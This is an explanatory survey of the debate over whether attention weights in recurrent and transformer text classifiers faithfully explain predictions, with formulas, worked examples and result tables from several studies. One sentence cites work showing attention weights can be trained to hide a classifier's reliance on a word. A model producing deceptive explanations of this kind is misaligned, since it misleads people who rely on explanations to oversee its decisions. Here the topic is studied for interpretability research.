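# Attention weights as explanations of transformer classifiers: the bias toward function words and the dispute over faithfulness

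## How attention works in a transformer classifier and what an explanation must do

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) and revise it several times using the other words. At each revision, the network computes attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the new vector. The weights lie between 0 and 1, require no extra computation, and are easy to display over the text as a heat map, so people often treat the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the label. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) describes this as one of two main ways to extract an explanation from the input text. The other is to select a few words first and give the classifier only those.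 Researchers have disagreed about using attention weights as explanations since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published experiments challenging the practice.

Medical researchers still use attention weights to explain classifiers. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) further trained LLaMA-3, a Meta language model with about 8 billion parameters, on the preoperative records of surgical patients at a Taiwanese hospital. The model assigns each patient one of five classes of physical status, with class I for the healthy. The team averaged the last layer's attention weights over its parallel attention computations, joined word fragments into phrases, and ranked the phrases by the final output token's attention weight on them. For one class III patient, the top thirty included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

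An anaesthetist would probably find that list sensible, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Before training, the team had removed standard English stopwords (words like "of" and "the") from the old discharge notes, so that part of the input had few such words left to receive attention. Even so, some highly ranked phrases in other cases were administrative or nonspecific. Chen and colleagues seem undecided about how to treat attention. They write that the pictures confirm the model's focus on diabetes, cirrhosis and stroke, but also that readers should treat attention as exploratory. Choosing between those views requires knowing what the displayed number measures.

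### From words to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned interpretability only in passing, as a possible side benefit. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the design to tasks such as classification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still treats BERT's scheme as the basic pattern for a fast classifier. This section uses BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in *BERT*, as its example.

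BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a special [CLS] token at the start. Every token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes its identity and position. Twelve successive layers then update all the vectors.

The rewriting inside a layer is the work of attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. One can think of the query as a search term, the key as an index entry, and the value as the content filed under that entry. The head compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, turns the comparisons into shares, and uses the shares to average the values. For all positions at once, the formula is

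$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key (64 in BERT-base, which splits its 768 dimensions among 12 heads). Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Written out for a single position $i$, the same computation is

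$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad s_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax function makes every weight positive and ensures that the weights each position gives add up to 1.

In an invented example, a classifier has labelled a film review "negative". In one head of the last layer, the [CLS] position compares its query with the keys of only three tokens, which keeps the arithmetic short.

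| Token | Raw score (after scaling) | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| dull | 1.3 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| film | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to 12.28, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's output at the [CLS] position is then $0.60\,v_{\text{of}}+0.30\,v_{\text{dull}}+0.10\,v_{\text{film}}$. A heat map of this head would shade "of" twice as dark as "dull", making "of" look like the main reason for the negative classification.

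A few properties of the softmax affect how to read such a map. Only differences between scores count: adding 5 to all three would leave the weights unchanged, while a gap of 0.7 makes one weight about twice another. The head must distribute all of its weight even if no token is useful to it. Because the weights are never negative, the map cannot show whether a word pushed the prediction towards or away from "negative". Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, considered this enough of a drawback to also try scores from before the softmax, which can be positive or negative. The weights also don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors they multiply, so a token with a large weight may contribute little if its value vector is very short.

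### What happens to the weighted average

The twelve heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds it to the input vector, a step called the residual connection. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, also with a residual connection. These connections carry each position's earlier vector to later layers without passing it through the attention weights.

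After the first layer, the vector at the position of "dull" is a contextualised representation, which combines information about "dull" with information from other tokens. Each further layer mixes the vectors again. By the twelfth layer, the vector at "of" may hold a good deal of information about "dull" and "film", and the weight of 0.60 applies to that mixture. Colouring the word "of" assumes that the vector at that position still represents the original word. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) think this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

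After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the final [CLS] vector. It multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per label and applies another softmax to get the label probabilities. LLaMA-3, used in the clinical example, differs in that each token can give weight only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. Chen and colleagues therefore read the weights from the output end.

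### Reducing 144 maps to one

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for every text. Each map has a row and a column for every token, which makes 1.44 million weights for a text of 100 tokens. A heat map with one score per token must reduce these to 100 numbers.

The most common method averages the attention heads in the last layer and takes the row of weights that [CLS] gives to the other tokens. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) calls the result CLS-A and justifies it on the grounds that all the information the classifier uses passes through [CLS]. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) gives this some support, pointing out that in the last layer the output depends only on the incoming [CLS] vector and the attention output for that position, so the layer's other rows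 have no effect on the prediction. But CLS-A leaves out the information that the incoming [CLS] vector has already collected through eleven earlier layers.

Averaging over heads is also a choice, and it can change which token ranks first. Suppose a second head in the example gives "of" 0.10, "dull" 0.55 and "film" 0.35. The average over the two heads is 0.35 for "of" and about 0.43 for "dull", so "dull" ranks first. Taking the larger of the two weights for each token gives "of" 0.60 and "dull" 0.55, so "of" ranks first again. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) states more generally that the average and the maximum can yield very different explanations of one prediction.

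Mylonas and colleagues catalogued the ways to read one weight per token from a transformer's attention maps. One can average the maps of a layer's heads, multiply them, or select a single head, and then do the same across layers. From the resulting map, one can take the weights that [CLS] gives, the weights that [CLS] receives, or the mean or maximum of each column. With $H$ heads and $M$ layers, this yields $(2+H)\times(2+M)\times 4$ readings, which is 784 for BERT-base. They found no reading that was clearly best, so they chose one separately for each text.

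That count leaves out other reductions. Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists among the standard methods for transformers, averages each layer's map with an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. *Learning to Explain* (2026) doesn't average heads. It keeps 24 numbers per token, one for each last-layer head in each direction between the token and [CLS], and trains another model to combine them. A claim that "attention" in BERT does or does not explain a prediction therefore needs to specify which reduction it uses.

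Most of the early experiments avoided this problem because they used a simpler kind of model. A recurrent network, typically an LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the text one word at a time and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each vector one weight, and the classifier receives the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. There is therefore only one attention map, and in this basic design no residual path bypasses it. The mixing problem remains, because $h_t$ already carries information from neighbouring words. The attention scores often come from a small network (additive attention) instead of a dot product. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report in *Is Attention Explanation?* that the two forms generally give the same results.

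The difference in architecture seems much more important. In Bibal and colleagues' table of the works that took part in the dispute, only five of the text-classification studies include a transformer, and four of those five also test a recurrent network. For most of their datasets, DeYoung and colleagues use a hybrid model with an LSTM and a separate attention layer on top of BERT. The attention scores they report come from that added layer rather than from any of BERT's own 144 attention maps.

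### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people would reject a heat map with "of" at the top. That objection mixes two complaints, lack of plausibility and lack of faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The "of" map is implausible, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it is unfaithful, because the vector at "of" may have carried the information that decided the case. The list with "cirrhosis" and "diabetes" is plausible, but nobody can tell from looking at it whether it is faithful.

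Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but played no part in the prediction. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how well people perform when given an explanation, and illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system. It highlights random content words (nouns, verbs and other words with a meaning of their own) when its prediction is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

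They therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. It should not use human-provided correct answers either, since wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. They apply the same rule to models whose makers call them inherently interpretable, a description that researchers had often given to attention.

Tests of faithfulness depend on assumptions about how a model reasons, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests. The first is that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third, which underlies heat maps, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent.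 Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and it fails for phrases such as "not bad", where each word's contribution depends on the other. Every method that assigns one number per word has this problem, whether or not it uses attention.

They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. That seems the right question to ask about attention weights too, and it makes a single counterexample much less decisive.

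### Post-hoc methods

Researchers usually judge attention by comparing it with post-hoc methods, which explain an already trained model from outside its normal computation. Like attention, these methods give each token an attribution score. Sarpong and Commey give the current definitions, in which $f(x)$ is the model's score for the predicted label.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one token, runs the classifier again, and records the change in output, $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 without "dull", then "dull" scores 0.35.

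LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and collects the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. A word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in a random order and noting how much the prediction changes as each one arrives; the average change over all possible orders is the word's score:

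$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the words in $S$ are present. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ such predictions, so in practice SHAP estimates the sum from a sample of subsets. Leave-one-out corresponds to the term in which $S$ contains every other word.

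Gradient times input scores each token without altering the text. For each number in the token's input vector, it computes how steeply the output rises or falls when that number changes slightly (the gradient) and multiplies this gradient by the number. The token's score is the sum of these products. The method takes little compute, but it can miss an important word if small changes to the actual input barely affect the output.

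Integrated gradients deals with that flatness by starting from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a vector of zeros, and moving to the real input in small steps, averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$. They depend on the baseline $x'$, as a toy case from Sarpong and Commey shows. For the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) credits each input with one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$. Both results are correct because each explains the change in $f$ from a different starting point.

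### Measuring faithfulness by removal

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the words or sentences that support each label. These marked passages are called rationales. The benchmark supplied two measures of faithfulness that much of the later literature uses. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation scores highest. Then

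$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the top-scored tokens, and it should be large for a faithful explanation. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other tokens, so lower is better. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident in its prediction without the tokens that supposedly explain it.

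Suppose the invented review gets 0.90 for "negative", 0.89 without "of", and 0.55 without "dull", while "of" alone gets 0.50 and "dull" alone gets 0.86. If $r$ is a single token, the attention map gives "of", with a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.40. Leave-one-out gives "dull", with 0.35 and 0.04. With other numbers the result could have gone the other way, and the attention weights alone would not be enough to tell. For a single token, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score itself, so no other method can score higher than leave-one-out on that measure. Both measures also rely on text with tokens removed, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

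Attention and the post-hoc methods score every token but set no cutoff for importance, so someone has to choose how many tokens go into $r$. DeYoung and colleagues tried two solutions. One takes as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other repeats the measurement with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. They also scored randomly ordered tokens for comparison, because deleting half of a text often disturbs a prediction regardless of which words are removed. ERASER measures plausibility separately, as agreement with the human rationales, and a method can do well on this measure while doing badly on the other two measures.

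## The case against attention weights as explanations

A heat map of attention weights implies that the darkest words are responsible for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) pointed out that many researchers had relied on this idea but nobody seemed to have tested it. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out. Moving the weights to different words should also change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heat map of the new weights would explain it just as well as the original.

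Jain and Wallace open with the example of a negative film review. A recurrent classifier scored it 0.01, which means "negative", and put a high attention weight on "waste" (in "what a waste of time"). They then found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" instead. With these weights and no other change to the model, the score was still 0.01.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

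Most of the experiments used a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. It reads the text forwards and backwards, so each word's vector reflects the words on both sides. Jain and Wallace trained these models for seven two-way classification tasks, for question answering, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained models that process each word separately before the attention layer, so that no word's vector contains information about its neighbours.

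For the gradient measure, they took the absolute value of the gradient for each word while holding the attention weights fixed. For leave-one-out, they recorded how far the label probabilities moved. They compared both rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on 67% of pairs, if there are no ties.

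The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. The two numbers in a cell are for the texts that the model assigned to each of the two classes.

| Task | Average length (tokens) | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | 19 | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Film reviews | 179 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
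| Drug reactions in tweets | 20 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 115 | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| World or business news | 36 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 2,188 | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.77 |

The average correlations for the recurrent models are all below 0.5, and for posts classified as baseball the attention ranking is almost unrelated to the other two rankings. In the sentence sentiment task, the correlation with gradients was statistically significant for only about half of the texts. It was significant for every hospital record, but mainly because the records are long. Even a weak correlation is significant when there are two thousand words to rank.

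The models that process words separately show much better agreement. This is partly because, with the attention weights held fixed, a word in such a model can affect the output only through its own term in the average, $\alpha_t h_t$, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. In a recurrent model, the word also affects the vectors at other positions, and its own attention weight does not measure that effect. The low correlations therefore seem to come largely from the encoder beneath the attention layer, so Jain and Wallace limit their conclusion to recurrent encoders.

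Jain and Wallace accept that gradients and leave-one-out may themselves be wrong about a model, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. But they reply that the two measures correlate better with each other than attention does with either. On average, τ between them was about 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. This helps their case, though two imperfect measures could also correlate because they share a flaw. Bibal and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who showed that attention weights are not Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates.

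### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace first tested whether the weights matter to the prediction by shuffling them. They randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words in a text, left the word vectors and output layer unchanged, and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a very large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

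They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the weights the model computed for a text $x$, and $\hat y(x,\alpha)$ the prediction when weights $\alpha$ replace them. The search looks for $k$ alternative sets of weights that

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big]+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

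$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no word has weight in both. The first sum increases as the alternatives differ more from the original weights, and the second increases as they differ more from one another. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. With two labels, this equals the absolute change in either probability. Jain and Wallace set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for classification, so an alternative could move the probability by at most one percentage point. They allowed 0.05 for question answering, which has many more possible outputs.

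For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69, which means that nearly all the weight had moved to other words. Such weights were somewhat harder to find when a single word held most of the original weight. But the relationship was weak, and every dataset had texts where one word had a high weight and the search still found a very different alternative.

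The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that kept the prediction the same. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those records are reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply when those words get little weight. Records without diabetes contain no such words, and their weights could be changed almost freely without affecting the prediction. The result of this test therefore depends on the task and the predicted class.

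The output layer receives only the weighted average, so very different weights can produce the same prediction when the vectors resemble each other, as they often do after a recurrent encoder. This can also happen when the text is repetitive. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", moving the weight from one to the other may change nothing, yet either word would be a fair reason for the label. The original heat map is then incomplete rather than false. Jain and Wallace concede that several explanations may be valid at once, though they would want the model to highlight all of them, and that the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights. Much of the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, relies on these two points. Some builders of classifiers have sided with Wiegreffe and Pinter. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction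 via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation.

The search does show that a reader cannot infer from a heat map that the prediction required those particular weights. Pruthi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that the weights a model does produce can also mislead, by hiding the classifier's reliance on a word.

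### Removing the items with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, a less demanding test than whether they identify the important words of the original text. Deleting a word from the text would also alter the neighbouring vectors, so they left the text unchanged, set one attention weight to zero, and rescaled the others to add up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.60 for "of", 0.30 for "dull" and 0.10 for "film", removing "of" gives "dull" 0.75 and "film" 0.25. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink towards zero and might be unlike any input the output layer received in training.

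Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted into five or ten ratings. Half of the models had one attention layer over all the words. The other half were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and in these they tested only the layer over sentences. They also varied the encoder beneath the attention. Some models had a recurrent encoder, which spreads information across the whole sequence, some had a convolutional encoder, which combines each item only with its close neighbours, and some had no encoder.

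Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, and the exceptions tended to be cases where the two items had nearly equal weights. These results support attention as an explanation, but the effect was often close to zero even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing the top sentence changed the predicted label for only 9% to 14% of the texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. Serrano and Smith think the evidence is probably spread over several sentences, any of which would be enough, but the result still surprised them because these models typically assign weights to ten sentences or fewer.

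They also ranked the items by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of this gradient and the attention weight. Jain and Wallace took gradients with respect to the input words, so the two studies' gradient results are not directly comparable. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed when they removed only the top-ranked item, in models with attention over words.

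| Encoder | Ranking | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent | Gradient | 7.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Recurrent | Product | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| None | Attention | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| None | Gradient | 4.8 | 11.4 | 19.9 | 7.4 |
| None | Product | 21.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 28.6 |

On this measure, attention beat the gradient alone in 14 of the 24 models, but the product beat attention in all 24.

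Serrano and Smith removed items in the order given by each ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but often far more than the gradient or the product of the gradient and attention. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of those models, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts. The product often needed slightly fewer than the gradient.

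Under every ranking, many items had to be removed before the label changed. In some of the models, the typical text kept its label until all or nearly all of the items were gone. Serrano and Smith argue that where attention covers hundreds of words, even the smallest set whose removal changes the label may be too large to serve as an explanation for a person.

Attention probably does worse partly because its weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word supports or opposes the predicted label. Suppose a review labelled "negative" includes the word "charming" with a high attention weight. Removing that word's vector makes the model more certain of "negative", so a ranking that starts with it wastes a removal. A gradient ranking would put "charming" near the bottom because the word counts against the predicted label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test measures which items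 support the winning label, and that one could instead measure which items most influence any label. Attention might do better on that measure, but anyone who offers a heat map as the reason for "negative" is making the claim that Serrano and Smith tested.

In models with attention over words, changing a label took many more removals with a recurrent encoder than with a convolutional one, and far fewer than either with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding of much higher correlations when words are processed separately. A recurrent encoder seems to copy the evidence for a label into many vectors, so enough remains after a few are removed, even when one of those is at the position of the decisive word.

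### Mixing in a transformer

In a transformer's later layers, attention weights apply to mixtures of words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of the original word is left in them. They ran 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases, with 58 tokens on average, through BERT-base. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they computed how sensitive it is to each input token $x_i$ and expressed this as a share of the total:

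$$c_{i,j}^{l}=\frac{\lVert\partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector's sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. That token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. A last-layer weight on "of" would therefore apply to a vector in which "of" itself typically accounts for between a tenth and a seventh of the sensitivity.

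The position is still informative. With 58 tokens, equal shares would be about 1.7% each, so a share of 10.7% is about six times larger. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, and with it they picked out the correct token from the same text 93% of the time. So a vector usually keeps enough information to identify its word, even though most of its content depends on other words. A heat map that colours the word "of" marks the right position, but readers can't tell from it whether the classifier used "of" or something that an earlier layer had moved there. The sensitivity shares are also calculated from gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes.

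### Transformer weights that have no effect

Brunner and colleagues also proved a version of Jain and Wallace's result for transformers, without searching for alternative weights. They showed that in a long text, the weights of an attention head are not identifiable, meaning that one cannot work them out uniquely from the head's output.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose each value vector is a single number, with 1 for "of", 3 for "dull" and 2 for "film". With weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the head's output is $0.60\times1+0.30\times3+0.10\times2=1.7$. Weights of 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60 also give $0.35\times1+0.05\times3+0.60\times2=1.7$. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, although "of" has the largest weight in the first and "film" has the largest in the second.

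The general proof works by counting dimensions. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by the layer's output matrix. If $a$ is the row of attention weights at some position, the head contributes $aT$ there. Adding a vector $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves this contribution unchanged if $\tilde aT=0$. For a text of $d_s$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, so when $d_s>d_v$ the solutions form a space of at least $d_s-d_v$ dimensions. The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes at most one dimension. They must also be non-negative, which holds for any small enough $\tilde a$ because the softmax makes every original weight positive.

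In BERT-base, $d_v$ is 64, so such alternatives exist for any text of more than 65 tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, the weights can move in at least 35 independent directions without affecting the output. The proof does not guarantee that they can move far, however, because no weight can fall below zero and heads often give most tokens a weight close to zero already. Some of the infinitely many alternative heat maps may therefore look almost the same as the original.

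*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that the proof treats the weights as free numbers even though a head has to compute them from queries and keys. When the analysis includes that step, identifiability also depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights have drawn a similar complaint, that the model might never produce them.

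Another result from Brunner and colleagues avoids that complaint because it concerns the weights BERT actually computes. They split the matrix of weights $A$ into a part that has no effect on the head's output and a remainder, which they call effective attention:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}A$$

Here $\text{LN}(T)$ is the space of all vectors that $T$ maps to zero. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts grew longer. BERT's raw weights peak in the middle layers on [SEP], a marker placed at the end of each segment of text, and peak sharply on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. The effective weights have neither peak, so at least some of the most conspicuous weights in a BERT heat map make no difference to the output. A drawback of effective attention is that its values can be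 negative and need not form a probability distribution.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace tested recurrent and convolutional models and models that process words separately. Serrano and Smith tested similar models and warned that multi-head attention and self-attention (which computes weights between positions in a text) might behave differently. Brunner and colleagues did test a transformer, but it was the released BERT-base, before any training as a classifier. Their proof also holds for a trained classifier because it depends only on the sizes of the matrices. The 10.7% figure and the disappearance of the [SEP] peak might change with further training.

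If the weak correlations carried over to transformers, a heat map of last-layer [CLS] weights would rank the words of a text quite differently from a ranking by the effect of deleting each word. There is some reason to expect this, because mixing seems to have lowered the correlations, and a transformer mixes its vectors at least as thoroughly as a recurrent encoder does. Newer measurements support this expectation. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), raw attention weights were worse than a measure that also uses the value vectors at predicting how removing tokens affects transformer language models.

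The experiments with altered weights are harder to transfer to BERT, because its residual connections let information bypass the attention weights in a way the recurrent models do not. Shuffling the last layer's weights might leave the prediction unchanged because [CLS] already held the answer. That would count against a heat map of the last layer, but it would not show that attention in the earlier layers was irrelevant. Zeroing the weight on the position of "dull" has the same limitation, since earlier layers may have copied the word's information to other positions. A transformer could therefore fail Serrano and Smith's removal test even if its attention weights, taken over all the layers, accurately described how the information reached [CLS].

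## The case for attention weights as explanations

Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that left a classifier's prediction unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such weights exist, but they don't think this disqualifies the weights that the model actually computed. Their defence is narrower than the title suggests, because they do not contest Jain and Wallace's other argument, that attention weights correlate weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and even call those experiments convincing.

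### One explanation among several

A trained attention layer computes its weights from the word vectors, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, one text at a time, and never produced a model that would assign the new weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this bypasses the learned computation. Ju and colleagues, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, go further and argue that a network with replaced weights no longer counts as a trained model.

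The other objection is that attention provides one explanation, not necessarily the only one. With two classes, the output reduces to a single number, while the average film review in these experiments has 179 weights. Many combinations of weights must give the same number, so finding a second combination is unsurprising and does not make the first one wrong. Sarpong and Commey still describe the position this way, with attention as one plausible hypothesis about a prediction.

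This argument works better for plausibility than for faithfulness, as Wiegreffe and Pinter recognise. If an explanation only has to be a believable account of a decision, several can coexist, and human judges have to assess them. If it has to be faithful, they agree that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness makes sense. When a model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, those weights do not show how it used the text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter insist that the alternative weights must come from a trained model.

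### Four tests on recurrent classifiers

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets, using the same kind of LSTM with a single attention layer. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The last four columns come from a simpler network that processes each word separately.

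| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
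| Sentence sentiment | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

The first test gives every word the same weight, both during and after training. This lowers the score by less than one point on the news and sports datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider attention unnecessary there and drop both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They keep the sentence sentiment dataset as a borderline case, although its score falls by 0.9 points, almost the same as the 0.8 points for the sports posts. The score falls by more than two points only on the two medical tasks and the film reviews.

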